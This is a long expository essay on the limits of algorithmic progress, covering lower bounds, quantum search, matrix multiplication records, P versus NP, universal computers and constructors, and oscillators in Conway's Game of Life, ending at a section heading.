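A better algorithm does the same task with less work, so it turns mathematics into practical capability more directly than almost anything else. Irreducibility, where it holds, limits how far the work can shrink, but people have rarely proved the minimum work a task requires. Where they have, we can calculate how much improvement is still possible.

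### Sorting and lower bounds

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can solve a problem with less than a given amount of work. The standard example is sorting a list with a program that can learn about the items only by comparing two at a time. Three items can start in any of six orders. Two comparisons, each with two possible results, give at most four patterns of results, so at least two of the six orders must produce the same pattern. The program would treat those two orders alike and get at least one wrong. Sorting three items therefore takes at least three comparisons in the worst case.

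The same counting argument applies to longer lists. A million items can start in 1,000,000! orders (the product of all the whole numbers up to a million), and k comparisons can tell apart at most 2^k of them. Sorting a million items therefore takes at least log2(1,000,000!), or about 18.49 million, comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, repeatedly merges two sorted lists into one by comparing their first remaining items. It needs at most about 18.95 million comparisons for a million items, so no future method that sorts by comparisons can reduce that maximum by more than about 2.5 percent.

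A program can also sort without comparing items. Suppose the million items are six-digit numbers. The program can put each number into one of ten piles according to its last digit, stack the piles in order, and repeat with the second-last digit and so on. Each pass keeps the previous order within every pile, so the list is sorted after six passes. This takes six million placements and no comparisons. The lower bound still holds, but only for programs that sort by comparing. Sorting by digits also has a limit, because any program must look at every item at least once.

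### Quantum search and noisy channels

Searching a list has a limit even for quantum computers. Suppose exactly one of N entries has some property and the only way to find it is to look entries up. An ordinary computer may have to look at nearly all of them. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that needs only about (π/4)√N look-ups, or 785 for a list of a million. We can picture the computer's state as an arrow that starts almost at right angles to the answer. Each look-up turns the arrow about 2/√N radians towards the answer, so the quarter turn takes about (π/4)√N look-ups.

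Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that when a quantum algorithm searches N candidates, the number of tests it needs must grow at least in proportion to √N. In 1999 Christof Zalka proved that no quantum algorithm can do the search in fewer tests than Grover's. So if irreducibility forces inventors into hopelessly large searches, quantum computers won't make them feasible. Finding the one good design among 10^100 would still take about 10^50 tests, which would take more than 10^23 times the age of the universe at a billion tests a second. The limit assumes that a test reveals only whether a candidate works. Some problems have a hidden pattern that lets quantum algorithms do far better.

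Communication engineers have come even closer to their limit. In 1948 Claude Shannon calculated the least signal power that can carry data through a given noisy channel at a given rate with as few errors as one likes. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed a family of error-correcting codes that, with long enough blocks of data, works within 0.0045 decibels of that limit, which is about 0.1 percent more power than the minimum. In their simulation of a code with blocks of ten million bits, the gap was 0.04 decibels, or about 0.9 percent. New codes can be shorter or easier to decode, but they can save almost no more power on that kind of channel. To send more data, engineers have to change the channel, for example by adding antennas or using more bandwidth.

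### Matrix multiplication

For some problems, the best known method and the best proven lower bound stayed far apart for decades. The most famous is matrix multiplication, which combines two square grids of numbers into a third. Computers do it constantly in graphics, simulation and machine learning. For grids with n rows and n columns, the textbook method takes n^3 multiplications. Any method needs at least about n^2 operations, because the result has n^2 entries. Researchers write the best possible growth as n^ω (this ω is unrelated to Chaitin's number) and are trying to find the exponent ω, which must lie between 2 and 3.

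In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can apply the method to larger matrices by repeatedly cutting each one into four blocks and treating the blocks as entries. Doubling the number of rows, n, then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, so the work grows roughly as n^2.81, where the exponent is log2(7). For matrices with 1,024 rows, the method takes about 280 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

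Progress after that was quick at first and then very slow. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) describes how Strassen lowered the bound to 2.479 in the 1980s and Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered it to 2.3755 in 1990. Refinements over the next 36 years lowered it by less than 0.005. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) moved the record from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Ignoring constant factors, this improvement would save about 0.2 percent of the work on matrices with a million rows. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test picks the best ones. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the bound to 2.371159.

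Also in October, OpenAI released proofs by an unnamed internal AI model that lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. Since the 1980s, researchers had made progress by packing many small matrix products into one calculation that takes few operations. The products shared some of their variables, and nobody knew how to combine them into one large product, so researchers discarded some of them to separate the rest. The new technique combines products that share one set of variables with almost no extra computation. Li shows that this step alone would have lowered Strassen's 2.479 to 2.322.

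OpenAI's model got from there to 2.25 by packing the products into polynomial multiplication, which takes unusually few multiplications. Two polynomials with ten coefficients each have 100 pairs of coefficients, but 19 multiplications are enough to find their product. The method evaluates both polynomials at 19 points, multiplies the two values at each point, and reconstructs the product from the results.

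Several mathematicians quickly wrote their own versions. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the result from complex numbers to every number system with the usual four operations. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turned it into an explicit recursive algorithm like Strassen's. These papers are also preprints, but a serious error is unlikely after so many independent reconstructions.

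Amanov and colleagues show that one can multiply an n by √n matrix by a √n by n matrix in barely more than n^2 operations. The result has n^2 entries, so no algorithm can lower the exponent further for matrices of these shapes.

Nobody will run these algorithms, because the constant factors that the exponent leaves out are enormous. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, knew of no implementation of the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors. Suppose a method takes 10^12 × n^2.25 operations. It needs fewer operations than the textbook n^3 method only when n^0.75 exceeds 10^12, which means matrices with 10^16 rows and 10^32 entries, too many for anyone to store. Even without the constant, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would make multiplying matrices with a million rows only about five times faster.

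On 24 November OpenAI claimed that 9/4 is also the lower bound, so the exponent cannot be improved further. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), OpenAI claims that any circuit for multiplying n by n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. The proof connects matrix multiplication to the problem of checking lists for repeated entries. If matrices could be multiplied with fewer of these operations, circuits could check many lists at once with less work than that problem requires.

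Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the number 9/4 than by the prospect of proving any lower bound above 2. He reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2, so at least one of the two claims is wrong. OpenAI published a partial check of its proof in Lean, a proof-checking program, but independent specialists still have to confirm the rest.

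People have mistaken the limits of a method for the limits of a problem before. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a broad class of refinements of the Coppersmith–Winograd approach could never bring the exponent below 2.3078. The new technique got below that number because it is outside that class. Amanov and colleagues proved that no combination of OpenAI's October ingredients can get below 9/4. Only a lower bound on the problem itself, like the one OpenAI claimed in November, would rule out better ingredients.

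### P versus NP

The largest gain that algorithms might still offer depends on whether P, a class of yes-or-no problems, is the same as NP, another such class. P contains the problems an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n^2 or n^3. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one that quickly.

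A typical NP problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a group of on-off switches can be set so that every rule on a list holds, where each rule concerns three switches. Checking one setting of all the switches is easy, but 100 switches have about 10^30 settings. Every problem in NP can be converted quickly into 3-SAT, including the search for a proof of limited length and the search for a design of limited size that a computer can check. A practical fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore let a civilization find a large share of the proofs and designs it could ever verify. Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists.

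Nobody has proved this, so for decades computer scientists used an assumption instead. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as c^n for some fixed number c above 1. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it with an algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly than c^n for every such c.

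Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean check covers a somewhat slower running time than the paper claims, but one fast enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. It also reports that P versus NP remains open because the algorithm is far too slow to count as polynomial. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, are organizing an independent review. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field, while Williams thought the result might lead to much more efficient computing in many areas.

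In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues estimate that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). They propose rebuilding these bounds on an older, weaker assumption, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1. Most of the bounds would survive in a slightly looser form. Bounds that rest on assumptions are good evidence about what people can do soon, but they don't prove where progress must stop.

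### Why limits are hard to prove

It is easy to show that hard problems exist. There are far fewer small circuits than there are yes-or-no functions of n bits, which number 2^(2^n), so most functions need enormous circuits. For 100 input bits, most need more than 10^27 logic gates. But until late 2026 nobody had proved that any specific problem in NP needs a number of gates that grows faster than in proportion to the length of the input. The best proofs established a minimum of about three gates per input bit. In Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), the MIT theorist Michael Sipser said "there's no road map" in the search for a proof.

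In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found one reason it is hard to prove that problems in NP need very large circuits. Most earlier proofs about circuits relied on a property that most functions have but no function with a small circuit has. A program could also test for this property fairly quickly, given the function's full table of outputs. Razborov and Rudich called such arguments natural proofs. The same test would distinguish a truly random table from one that a small circuit had produced to look random. But if cryptographers are right that some functions are easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse, they can build small circuits whose tables no such test can tell from random ones. In that case, natural proofs can't show that problems in NP need very large circuits.

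OpenAI's matrix paper may contain an advance that the company did not announce. Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the proof includes a lower bound for checking whether a list of n items contains a repeat. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the bound is at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a. It would be the first bound for an ordinary problem on unrestricted circuits to grow faster than the input size. Specialists haven't confirmed it. Infobae quotes Zamir as saying that if the chance of settling P versus NP was 1 percent the day before, perhaps it is now 5 percent. Even if the bound holds, it is far from separating P from NP, which would take a bound that grows faster than every fixed power of n.

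### The fastest small programs

Another way to find true limits is to try every program up to some size. Wolfram's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* does this for small Turing machines that read a whole number in binary and leave another on the tape. There are 4,096 machines with two states and two symbols. The ones that always stop compute 189 different functions, and 105 of those functions have only one machine that computes them. For eight functions, the fastest machine takes about 2n^2 steps on inputs of n digits, and trying every machine makes it certain that none of that size is faster.

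The almost three million three-state machines compute about 18,000 functions, and some of these functions take exponentially growing time on every three-state machine that computes them. One such function is nearly trivial, because the difference between its output and its input repeats every 16 numbers. Among the 4.3 billion four-state machines, Wolfram found one that computes it in at most seven steps, however long the input. For another function, which has the longest running times he found, four-state machines were not significantly faster. He conjectures that for more and more functions, larger machines will bring no significant speed-up. His counts for larger machines are estimates, because two machines can agree on many inputs before they differ. He found two-state machines that agree on every input up to 26 but differ at 27.

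### Problems with no best algorithm

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computable functions have no program that is best, or even close to best, because a larger program can always be much faster. In one version of his speed-up theorem, there is a computable function f such that for every program that computes f in T steps, another program computes it in at most log2(T) steps, on all but finitely many inputs. The faster program can be sped up in the same way, and so on forever. If the first program takes 2^1000 steps on some long input, the next may take 1,000, and the one after that about 10.

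Blum's speedup theorem is consistent with the convergence argument, which rules out endless progress on a fixed goal, because each speedup is guaranteed only on all but finitely many inputs. On any single input, the number of steps is a whole number and can't keep falling forever. Each new program in the chain must therefore begin its advantage at a later input, so only finitely many of the speedups matter on the inputs that anyone will ever use. Blum also proved in 1971 that no general procedure can take a program for a function and always return one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. The functions in his speedup theorem are artificial, and nobody has found a useful problem that behaves like them.

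In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method, universal search, that no algorithm can beat by more than a constant factor on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding switch settings for 3-SAT. Universal search runs every possible program at the same time, giving a program of k bits about 1/2^k of the computing time, and checks whatever each one prints. If some program of 1,000 bits finds solutions in t steps, universal search finds them in about 2^1000 × t steps, plus the time needed for checking. The factor 2^1000 doesn't grow with the input, so if P equals NP, universal search already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time when they exist. But 2^1000 is about 10^301, and no civilization could wait for that many steps, even if t were 1.

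In 2002 Marcus Hutter reduced the factor to 5 and dropped the requirement that solutions be easy to check. His algorithm searches through proofs in a formal system for programs that provably solve the problem, each with a provable time limit, and switches to the one with the best limit. On any input it takes at most 5 times the limit of any such program, plus a fixed delay and many times the time needed to calculate that limit. The fixed delay comes from the proof search. If the proof for the best program is 10,000 bits long, the delay is around 2^10,000 steps, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

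Hutter's theorem is consistent with Blum's. If we apply Hutter's algorithm to Blum's function f, some other program must be vastly faster on nearly all inputs. By Hutter's theorem, that program can't have both a proof of correctness and a provable time limit that is close to its real running time and easy to calculate. The endless speed-ups therefore depend on programs whose speed or correctness can't be proved from the chosen axioms. Stronger axioms would allow proofs for some more of them.

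In 1973, Levin gave an algorithm for problems with checkable solutions that is asymptotically optimal, meaning optimal up to a constant factor on large inputs. Nearly all the useful work of designing algorithms for these problems has gone into reducing that constant factor. A proof that an algorithm is asymptotically optimal therefore doesn't show that people can solve the problem in practice.

### More computing time solves more problems

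With a faster computer, people can also solve problems that were previously out of reach. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that more computing time always allows this, a result now called the time hierarchy theorem. For example, some problems can be solved in about n^3 steps for an input of size n, but not in about n^2.

The proof adapts the argument that the halting problem is unsolvable. Let E be a program that takes the text of any program P, of length n, and runs P on its own text for up to n^3 steps. If P answers yes within that limit, E answers no. Otherwise, E answers yes. Suppose some program Q solved the same problem as E in about n^2 steps. One can add useless instructions to Q until its text is long enough for E to finish running it within the limit. E's answer on Q's own text is then the opposite of Q's, so Q doesn't solve the same problem.

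E is as artificial as the program D in the halting proof, but the time hierarchy theorem has consequences for ordinary problems. J. M. Robson used results of this kind to prove in 1984 that the time needed for perfect play at checkers on an n by n board grows exponentially with n. Larger boards therefore provide endless harder problems, and no algorithm will ever make them all easy. A civilization could master more of them only by using more computing time, which takes matter and energy. The theorem shows that a civilization can keep solving new problems if its computing power grows without limit, but it doesn't guarantee any new ones once that growth stops.

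### The record so far

Sherry and Thompson reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to measure how fast algorithms have improved. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, and counted a new algorithm as progress if it took fewer steps on large inputs in the worst case. Around half the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, mostly because researchers replaced a method that took exponential time with one that didn't.

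Algorithms improved faster on larger inputs. For inputs of a thousand items, 18 percent of the algorithm families improved faster than computer hardware did, compared with 30 percent for a million items and 43 percent for a billion. The median family improved by 6 percent a year for a thousand items and by 28 percent a year for a billion.

One example is finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum, a problem that comes up in genetics. For a list of a million numbers, adding up every possible stretch takes about 10^18 steps. Ulf Grenander's method takes about 10^12, a million times fewer. Within a few years, Jay Kadane found a method that reads the list once, in about a million steps. Almost no further speedup is possible, because any correct method must look at every number.

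Many other problems have reached the same point. Sherry and Thompson found that researchers in the 1970s developed the first algorithms for 23 new families and improved 34 percent of existing families. Both rates fell afterwards. Liu (2022), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, compared the same families with their known lower bounds and concluded that more than three-quarters were already very close to optimal. In the abstract of a keynote talk, *Algorithm Improvement*, Thompson wrote that nearly two-thirds are asymptotically optimal, which he called "a triumph for the field, but also a challenge for future progress".

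These surveys probably overstate how finished the subject is. Textbooks favour old and well-understood problems, and Sherry and Thompson left out methods that give approximate answers or work well only on typical inputs, which account for much recent progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an experiment in which modern programs for 3-SAT and similar problems, running on old computers, solved about as many problems as old programs on modern computers. It estimates that, across several fields, better algorithms have often been worth a doubling of computing power every one to two years. Progress on newer goals can therefore be rapid even if textbook problems have little room left for improvement.

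Some of the most recent gains come from AI systems that search for algorithms. When AlphaEvolve appeared in 2025, its best-known mathematical result was a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice requires. Google DeepMind also reported two savings in its own operations. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, and a 23 percent speedup of one routine used in training the company's Gemini language models shortened the whole training by 1 percent.

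These are the company's own figures, and at Google's scale the savings are worth a great deal of money. But speeding up one routine saves little when it is a small part of the job. If a 23 percent speed-up shortened training by 1 percent, the routine took only about 5 percent of the training time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

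## Universal computers and universal constructors

People can usually run a new algorithm on the computers they already have. Google's savings from AlphaEvolve, for example, required new programs but no new kind of machine. This works because a single machine can imitate every other computing machine, as Turing showed in 1936. Machines that build things may have a universal version too. If so, a civilization could invent every kind of machine it needs and still keep finding new uses for them.

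### One machine that imitates the others

A Turing machine's rules form a finite table, and Turing saw that a second machine, called a universal machine, could work from a written copy of it. One rule might be "in state 3, on reading 1, write 0, move right and enter state 7". The universal machine's tape starts with the first machine's rules, the contents of the first machine's tape, and a note of its current state and position. The universal machine finds the rule that matches the noted state and the symbol at the noted position, changes the symbol and updates the note. It repeats this until the first machine would stop.

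The universal machine has a short, fixed table, yet it can imitate a machine with a million states because it records that machine's state on the tape, which has unlimited room. Searching the other machine's rules at every step makes the imitation slow, but the result is the same.

The physicist David Deutsch calls this kind of change a "jump to universality". In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, excerpted in Nat Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, he compares it to the history of numerals. People could add symbols for larger and larger numbers, but there was always a largest symbol. Ten digits can represent every whole number when a digit's value depends on its position, so no more symbols are needed.

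The Church–Turing thesis amounts to the claim that computing made such a jump. But it covers only what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* calls effective computations, roughly those a person could do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. It doesn't rule out a physical device that does something no such person could.

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed the physical principle that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. Turing's machine doesn't satisfy this principle in classical physics, where quantities vary continuously, because it has only countably many possible inputs. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knows, it satisfies the principle. This computer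 computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as Turing's machine.

Two computers with different abilities can be combined into a larger one that has the abilities of both. Deutsch saw "no purely logical reason" why engineers couldn't keep adding abilities this way forever. In practice, if memory is unlimited, they soon reach a point where extra hardware adds no new functions.

The limit is therefore an empirical claim, and a discovery in physics could overturn it. Deutsch imagined a device that reports whether any given program ever stops. It could settle Goldbach's conjecture by examining the 26-state machine that stops only if the conjecture is false. If the device wrongly reported that a program would never stop, an ordinary computer could expose the error by running the program until it stopped. No number of tests could prove the device right, but Deutsch pointed out that we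 trust calculators because we trust the physical theory behind their design, not because we have checked all their answers. The basic postulates of quantum theory don't forbid such a device, so if it is impossible, the reason must lie in more specific facts about physics.

### What still changes after universality

If Deutsch's principle is true, no future hardware will compute a function that an ordinary computer couldn't compute with enough time and memory. Engineers can still make computers faster and give them more memory, and people can still write new programs.

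A quantum computer can compute only the functions an ordinary computer can, but it may need less time or memory. An ordinary computer can imitate one by storing a number for every combination of values its quantum bits can take. Fifty quantum bits need about 10^15 numbers, and 300 need about 2 × 10^90, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The quantum advantage varies by task, and no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list faster than Grover's. Quantum computers can also reproduce truly random processes, which Turing's machine can't because its rules fix every step.

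A civilization can't rely on a calculation that would outlast the Sun, so a faster computer may still give it a capability that it previously had only in principle. More memory can do the same, though it takes more matter. New programs can matter as much as new hardware, as the experiment with old and modern 3-SAT programs suggests.

### Von Neumann's constructor

A computer turns symbols into other symbols, but most technology also changes physical things. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. A factory is normally more complicated than its products, so in a chain of machines building machines, it seems that each must be simpler than the one that built it.

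John von Neumann imagined a machine floating on a surface among unlimited spare parts: girders, contracting muscles, devices that weld and cut, and simple components that process signals. The machine has four parts.

- The constructor reads a coded description of any machine and assembles that machine from the loose parts.
- The copier duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The controller switches the other parts on in the right order and releases the finished machine.
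- The instruction tape contains the description. Von Neumann made it from a chain of girders, with a side piece for each 1 and no side piece for each 0.

The controller first has the copier make two copies of the tape. The constructor then builds a new machine from one copy, destroying that copy in the process. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and separates that machine from the parent. If the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller, the machine has reproduced itself, including its tape. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describe a version in which the copier makes three copies, so that the parent can keep one and reproduce again. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that a second set of instructions isn't logically necessary.

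A self-reproducing machine has to both read its instruction tape and copy it. If it only copied the tape, it would produce tapes and no machines. If it only read the tape, the new machine would have no instructions unless the tape also described itself. But a part-by-part description of a tape is at least as long as the tape, which leaves no room to describe anything else. Copying avoids this problem because the copier duplicates the marks without interpreting them. Cells also use their DNA in both ways, making proteins according to its code and separately copying it letter by letter.

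Von Neumann also considered a machine that copies another machine by inspecting it directly. He thought this would be harder, because a machine's parts connect in all directions, while a copier can work along a tape one link at a time.

The tape can also describe some other device, D, which the machine then builds along with its own copy. A random change to D's description passes to later generations, while a change to the description of the other parts usually makes the next generation sterile. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted machines that could do arbitrary useful tasks besides reproducing, and evolve to do more complex ones. He believed that machines below some minimum size can build only machines simpler than themselves, and guessed that the minimum was millions of parts.

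He later moved the design to a grid of cells like a cellular automaton's. Programmers first ran a version of it in 1994, using slightly extended rules. Hobbyists have since built constructors in the Game of Life, a simpler grid world.

A universal constructor can build only what some machine in its world could build, and that doesn't include everything people can describe. In the world of rule 110, for example, the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row, so no machine could build it.

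### Deutsch's argument for endless knowledge

Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, defines a constructor more broadly, as anything that can cause a physical transformation and remain able to cause it again. Catalysts and factories come close. He calls a transformation possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it or how well the constructor could keep its ability to do so. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) centers on the difference between possible transformations and events that the laws of motion merely permit. Random jostling can occasionally assemble a car from its parts, but not reliably. A possible transformation is therefore much like a capability, except that people may not yet know how to bring it about.

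In passages that Nat Eliason quotes, Deutsch claims that every transformation, with given time and resources, is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". His 2012 paper explains why there is no third case. If an obstacle would defeat every attempt, whatever anyone knew, then the statement that it would do so is itself a law of nature, and the transformation is forbidden. Any other obstacle comes from a lack of knowledge or wealth. The claim is therefore true almost by definition, and it doesn't show how many important transformations are achievable.

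Deutsch's case that knowledge has no end also relies on the idea that even our best theories always contain mistakes. When people correct one mistake, they meet new problems, which are also soluble. According to The Marginalian (2011), he thinks progress is unbounded and need not end in catastrophe or completion. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that the world will never be perfect, even after people have eliminated everything they now see as a problem.

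Deutsch nevertheless expects a final kind of machine, the universal constructor, which he defines as a programmable constructor that can do whatever any possible programmable constructor can do. It can match a specialized machine by building one and having it do the work. He defines wealth as the set of transformations someone can perform without creating new knowledge, and expects it to consist "almost entirely of knowledge" once universal constructors exist. So he accepts that the kinds of machine will level off, but thinks the range of things people make them do never will.

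Progress levels off only for the machine that builds the others. A fusion reactor built by a universal constructor would still be a new machine in the ordinary sense, and someone would still have to design it.

### Owning the machine and knowing what to make

Cells contain something close to a universal constructor for proteins. A ribosome links amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies, and Deutsch uses it as an example of a programmable constructor. The usual 20 kinds of amino acid allow about 10^130 different chains of 100. Cells have used the same basic machine for more than three billion years, and evolution and biochemists are still adding to the proteins it makes.

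Vaccine makers used this in 2020, when they sent RNA encoding a coronavirus protein to the ribosomes in people's own cells. The ribosomes already existed, so the new capability came from having the right instructions and from years of earlier work on getting RNA safely into cells.

A universal constructor doesn't by itself give its owner every capability. Someone who has the machine but no design for a drug can't reliably make the drug, and trying every design in turn would usually take far too long. Bostrom's definition of technology includes useful information, so a civilization that lacked important designs would not have completed its technology, however good its machines were.

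A defender of completion can reply with Bostrom's point about perceptible differences, which suggests that only finitely many designs are worth having. Deutsch's argument doesn't exclude this, because people could correct mistakes forever while each correction added less to what they could do. To exclude it, he also needs to claim that new problems will keep being important, which doesn't follow from the claim that problems are soluble.

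The knowledge needed for a task may also be out of reach. Suppose someone encrypts a file with a random 300-bit key, using a cipher with no exploitable weakness, and then destroys the key. No law of nature forbids decrypting the file, and the required knowledge is only 300 bits long. But there are about 2 × 10^90 possible keys, and even Grover's algorithm would need about 10^45 steps to search them. Deutsch's claim still holds for this file, but no civilization could count on reading it.

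### Paths, materials and whether the machine can exist

A useful machine might be able to keep running if it existed, even if nobody could make one from natural materials. Deutsch counts a task as impossible if only such a machine could perform it, because every chain of steps towards a constructor must begin with things that occur naturally. His definition therefore accounts for construction paths and materials in general, but a particular civilization may still lack something it needs, because what occurs naturally depends partly on local conditions.

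Some energy requirements also don't depend on knowledge. Deutsch considers turning a mass m of hydrogen into a larger mass M of gold, which takes at least (M − m)c^2 of energy. Turning half a kilogram of hydrogen into a kilogram of gold would therefore take at least 4.5 × 10^16 joules, or about 12.5 billion kilowatt-hours.

Deutsch also proposes, as a law of physics, that any network of possible tasks is possible if each task's output can serve as the next task's input. Bostrom relies on a similar idea when he argues that a long chain of feasible steps can only cause delay. In *Tests of constructor theory*, Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) infer that the early universe must have provided raw materials for constructors. Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and he accepts that it may be only approximately true.

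Some physicists have argued that quantum theory rules out a universal constructor. *Quantum mechanical Universal constructor* presents a proof that no deterministic one can work with finite resources. Quantum theory forbids a machine that can copy arbitrary quantum states, and a machine can reliably copy different programs only if their states are perfectly distinguishable. There are infinitely many quantum states to build, but a finite memory can hold only finitely many distinguishable programs. The physicist Chiara Marletto replied in *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014) that this argument confuses self-reproduction with copying exact quantum states. An organism's offspring don't need to match it atom for atom, and if they did, evolution would be impossible. A finite list of programs can be enough when products only need to meet a specification within some tolerance.

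Nobody has proved that a universal constructor can exist in our universe. Deutsch's argument for one starts with a robot that has human-like hands and can follow any instructions that engineers can follow. If another species could do something that this robot couldn't, a machine containing both species' robots could do the work of both. He finds it implausible that any law would forbid this, and conjectures that a proof will follow from other principles. Marletto and colleagues still treat the universal constructor's existence as an assumption.

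Deutsch's argument also combines only two robots at a time. If there were endless kinds of robot, each able to do something that no earlier combination could, no finite machine would include them all. Such a series is logically possible for computers too, but decades of experience are evidence against it, because extra hardware stopped letting them compute new functions. Nobody has comparable experience with general-purpose constructors.

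## Half a century of engineering in the Game of Life

The Game of Life is one artificial world in which people have long experience with general-purpose constructors. The mathematician John Conway invented it, and a column in *Scientific American* made it famous in 1970. People have known all its laws from the start, yet they still build new things in it every year. Life therefore lets us see how invention proceeds when no basic science is left to do.

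### The rule and the basic objects

Life is a cellular automaton on an unlimited square grid. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, or generation, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. Every other cell is dead in the next generation.

For example, in a row of three live cells, the middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while the cells at the ends have one each and die. The dead cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come alive. The row becomes a column, and a generation later it is a row again.

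This pattern, the blinker, is an oscillator, which repeats in the same place. Its period, the number of generations it takes to repeat, is 2. A pattern that never changes, such as a two-by-two block, is a still life. A spaceship repeats in a new place. The smallest spaceship, the glider, has five live cells and moves one cell diagonally every four generations.

In 1970 Bill Gosper found the first pattern that grows forever, a gun that fires a glider every 30 generations. Two clusters called queen bees shuttle back and forth, and each time they meet they produce a glider. Blocks at the ends remove the debris that would otherwise wreck the mechanism. Gliders can serve as signals, so the gun could act as a clock for the circuits enthusiasts built.

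### Oscillators of every period

Enthusiasts wondered early on whether oscillators of every period exist. A single example is enough to show that a given period is possible.

Large periods turned out to be easier to settle than small ones. *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023) explains that early enthusiasts settled all sufficiently large periods by imagining a reflector. This is a group of still lifes that turns a glider through a right angle and then returns to its original state. Several reflectors could send gliders round a closed track, and a longer track would give a longer period. Nobody had a reflector, but a universal constructor could make one possible. The arriving glider would start a chain of collisions that built the constructor, which would send out a new glider, rebuild the still lifes and destroy itself. So at most finitely many periods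 could be impossible.

In 1996 David Buckingham used tracks with a different kind of signal to make oscillators of every period from 61 up. In 2013 Mike Playle found the Snark, a small reflector that is ready for another glider after 43 generations. Four Snarks can form a rectangular track n diagonals wide and m diagonals high, which a glider takes 8(n + m + 1) generations to go round. With eight evenly spaced gliders on the track, the pattern repeats every n + m + 1 generations, when each glider reaches the next one's place. Setting n + m = 42 gives period 43, and larger rectangles give every larger period.

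Enthusiasts had to find the smaller periods one at a time. In 2000 they still lacked twelve: 19, 23, 27, 31, 34, 37, 38, 39, 41, 43, 51 and 53. By the end of 2022 only 19 and 41 were left. According to the *Game of Life Status page* on LifeWiki, the enthusiasts' encyclopedia, Mitchell Riley found period 19 on 14 July 2023 and Brown found period 41 a week later. Brown's program had been finding reactions that repeated every 41 generations, but they produced only short-lived sparks, and a track needs gliders. After a change to make it look for uses of the sparks, the program quickly found a reflector that combined two of these reactions.

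Oscillators of every period are now known, so enthusiasts have moved on to narrower goals. They look for the smallest oscillator of each period, and for oscillators in which every cell repeats at the full period and no faster. Brown and colleagues report a construction of the second kind for all periods from 949 up, but nobody knows whether one exists for period 7. Enthusiasts have also argued about which oscillators should count. Some used to reject those that simply combine two smaller ones, such as periods 4 and 5 to make 20, as too boring.

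Showing that a pattern cannot exist can also complete a goal. According to LifeWiki's *One-cell-thick pattern*, Keith Amling verified in December 2025 that no one-cell-thick oscillator has a period from 3 to 11.

### Guns and the limit of 14

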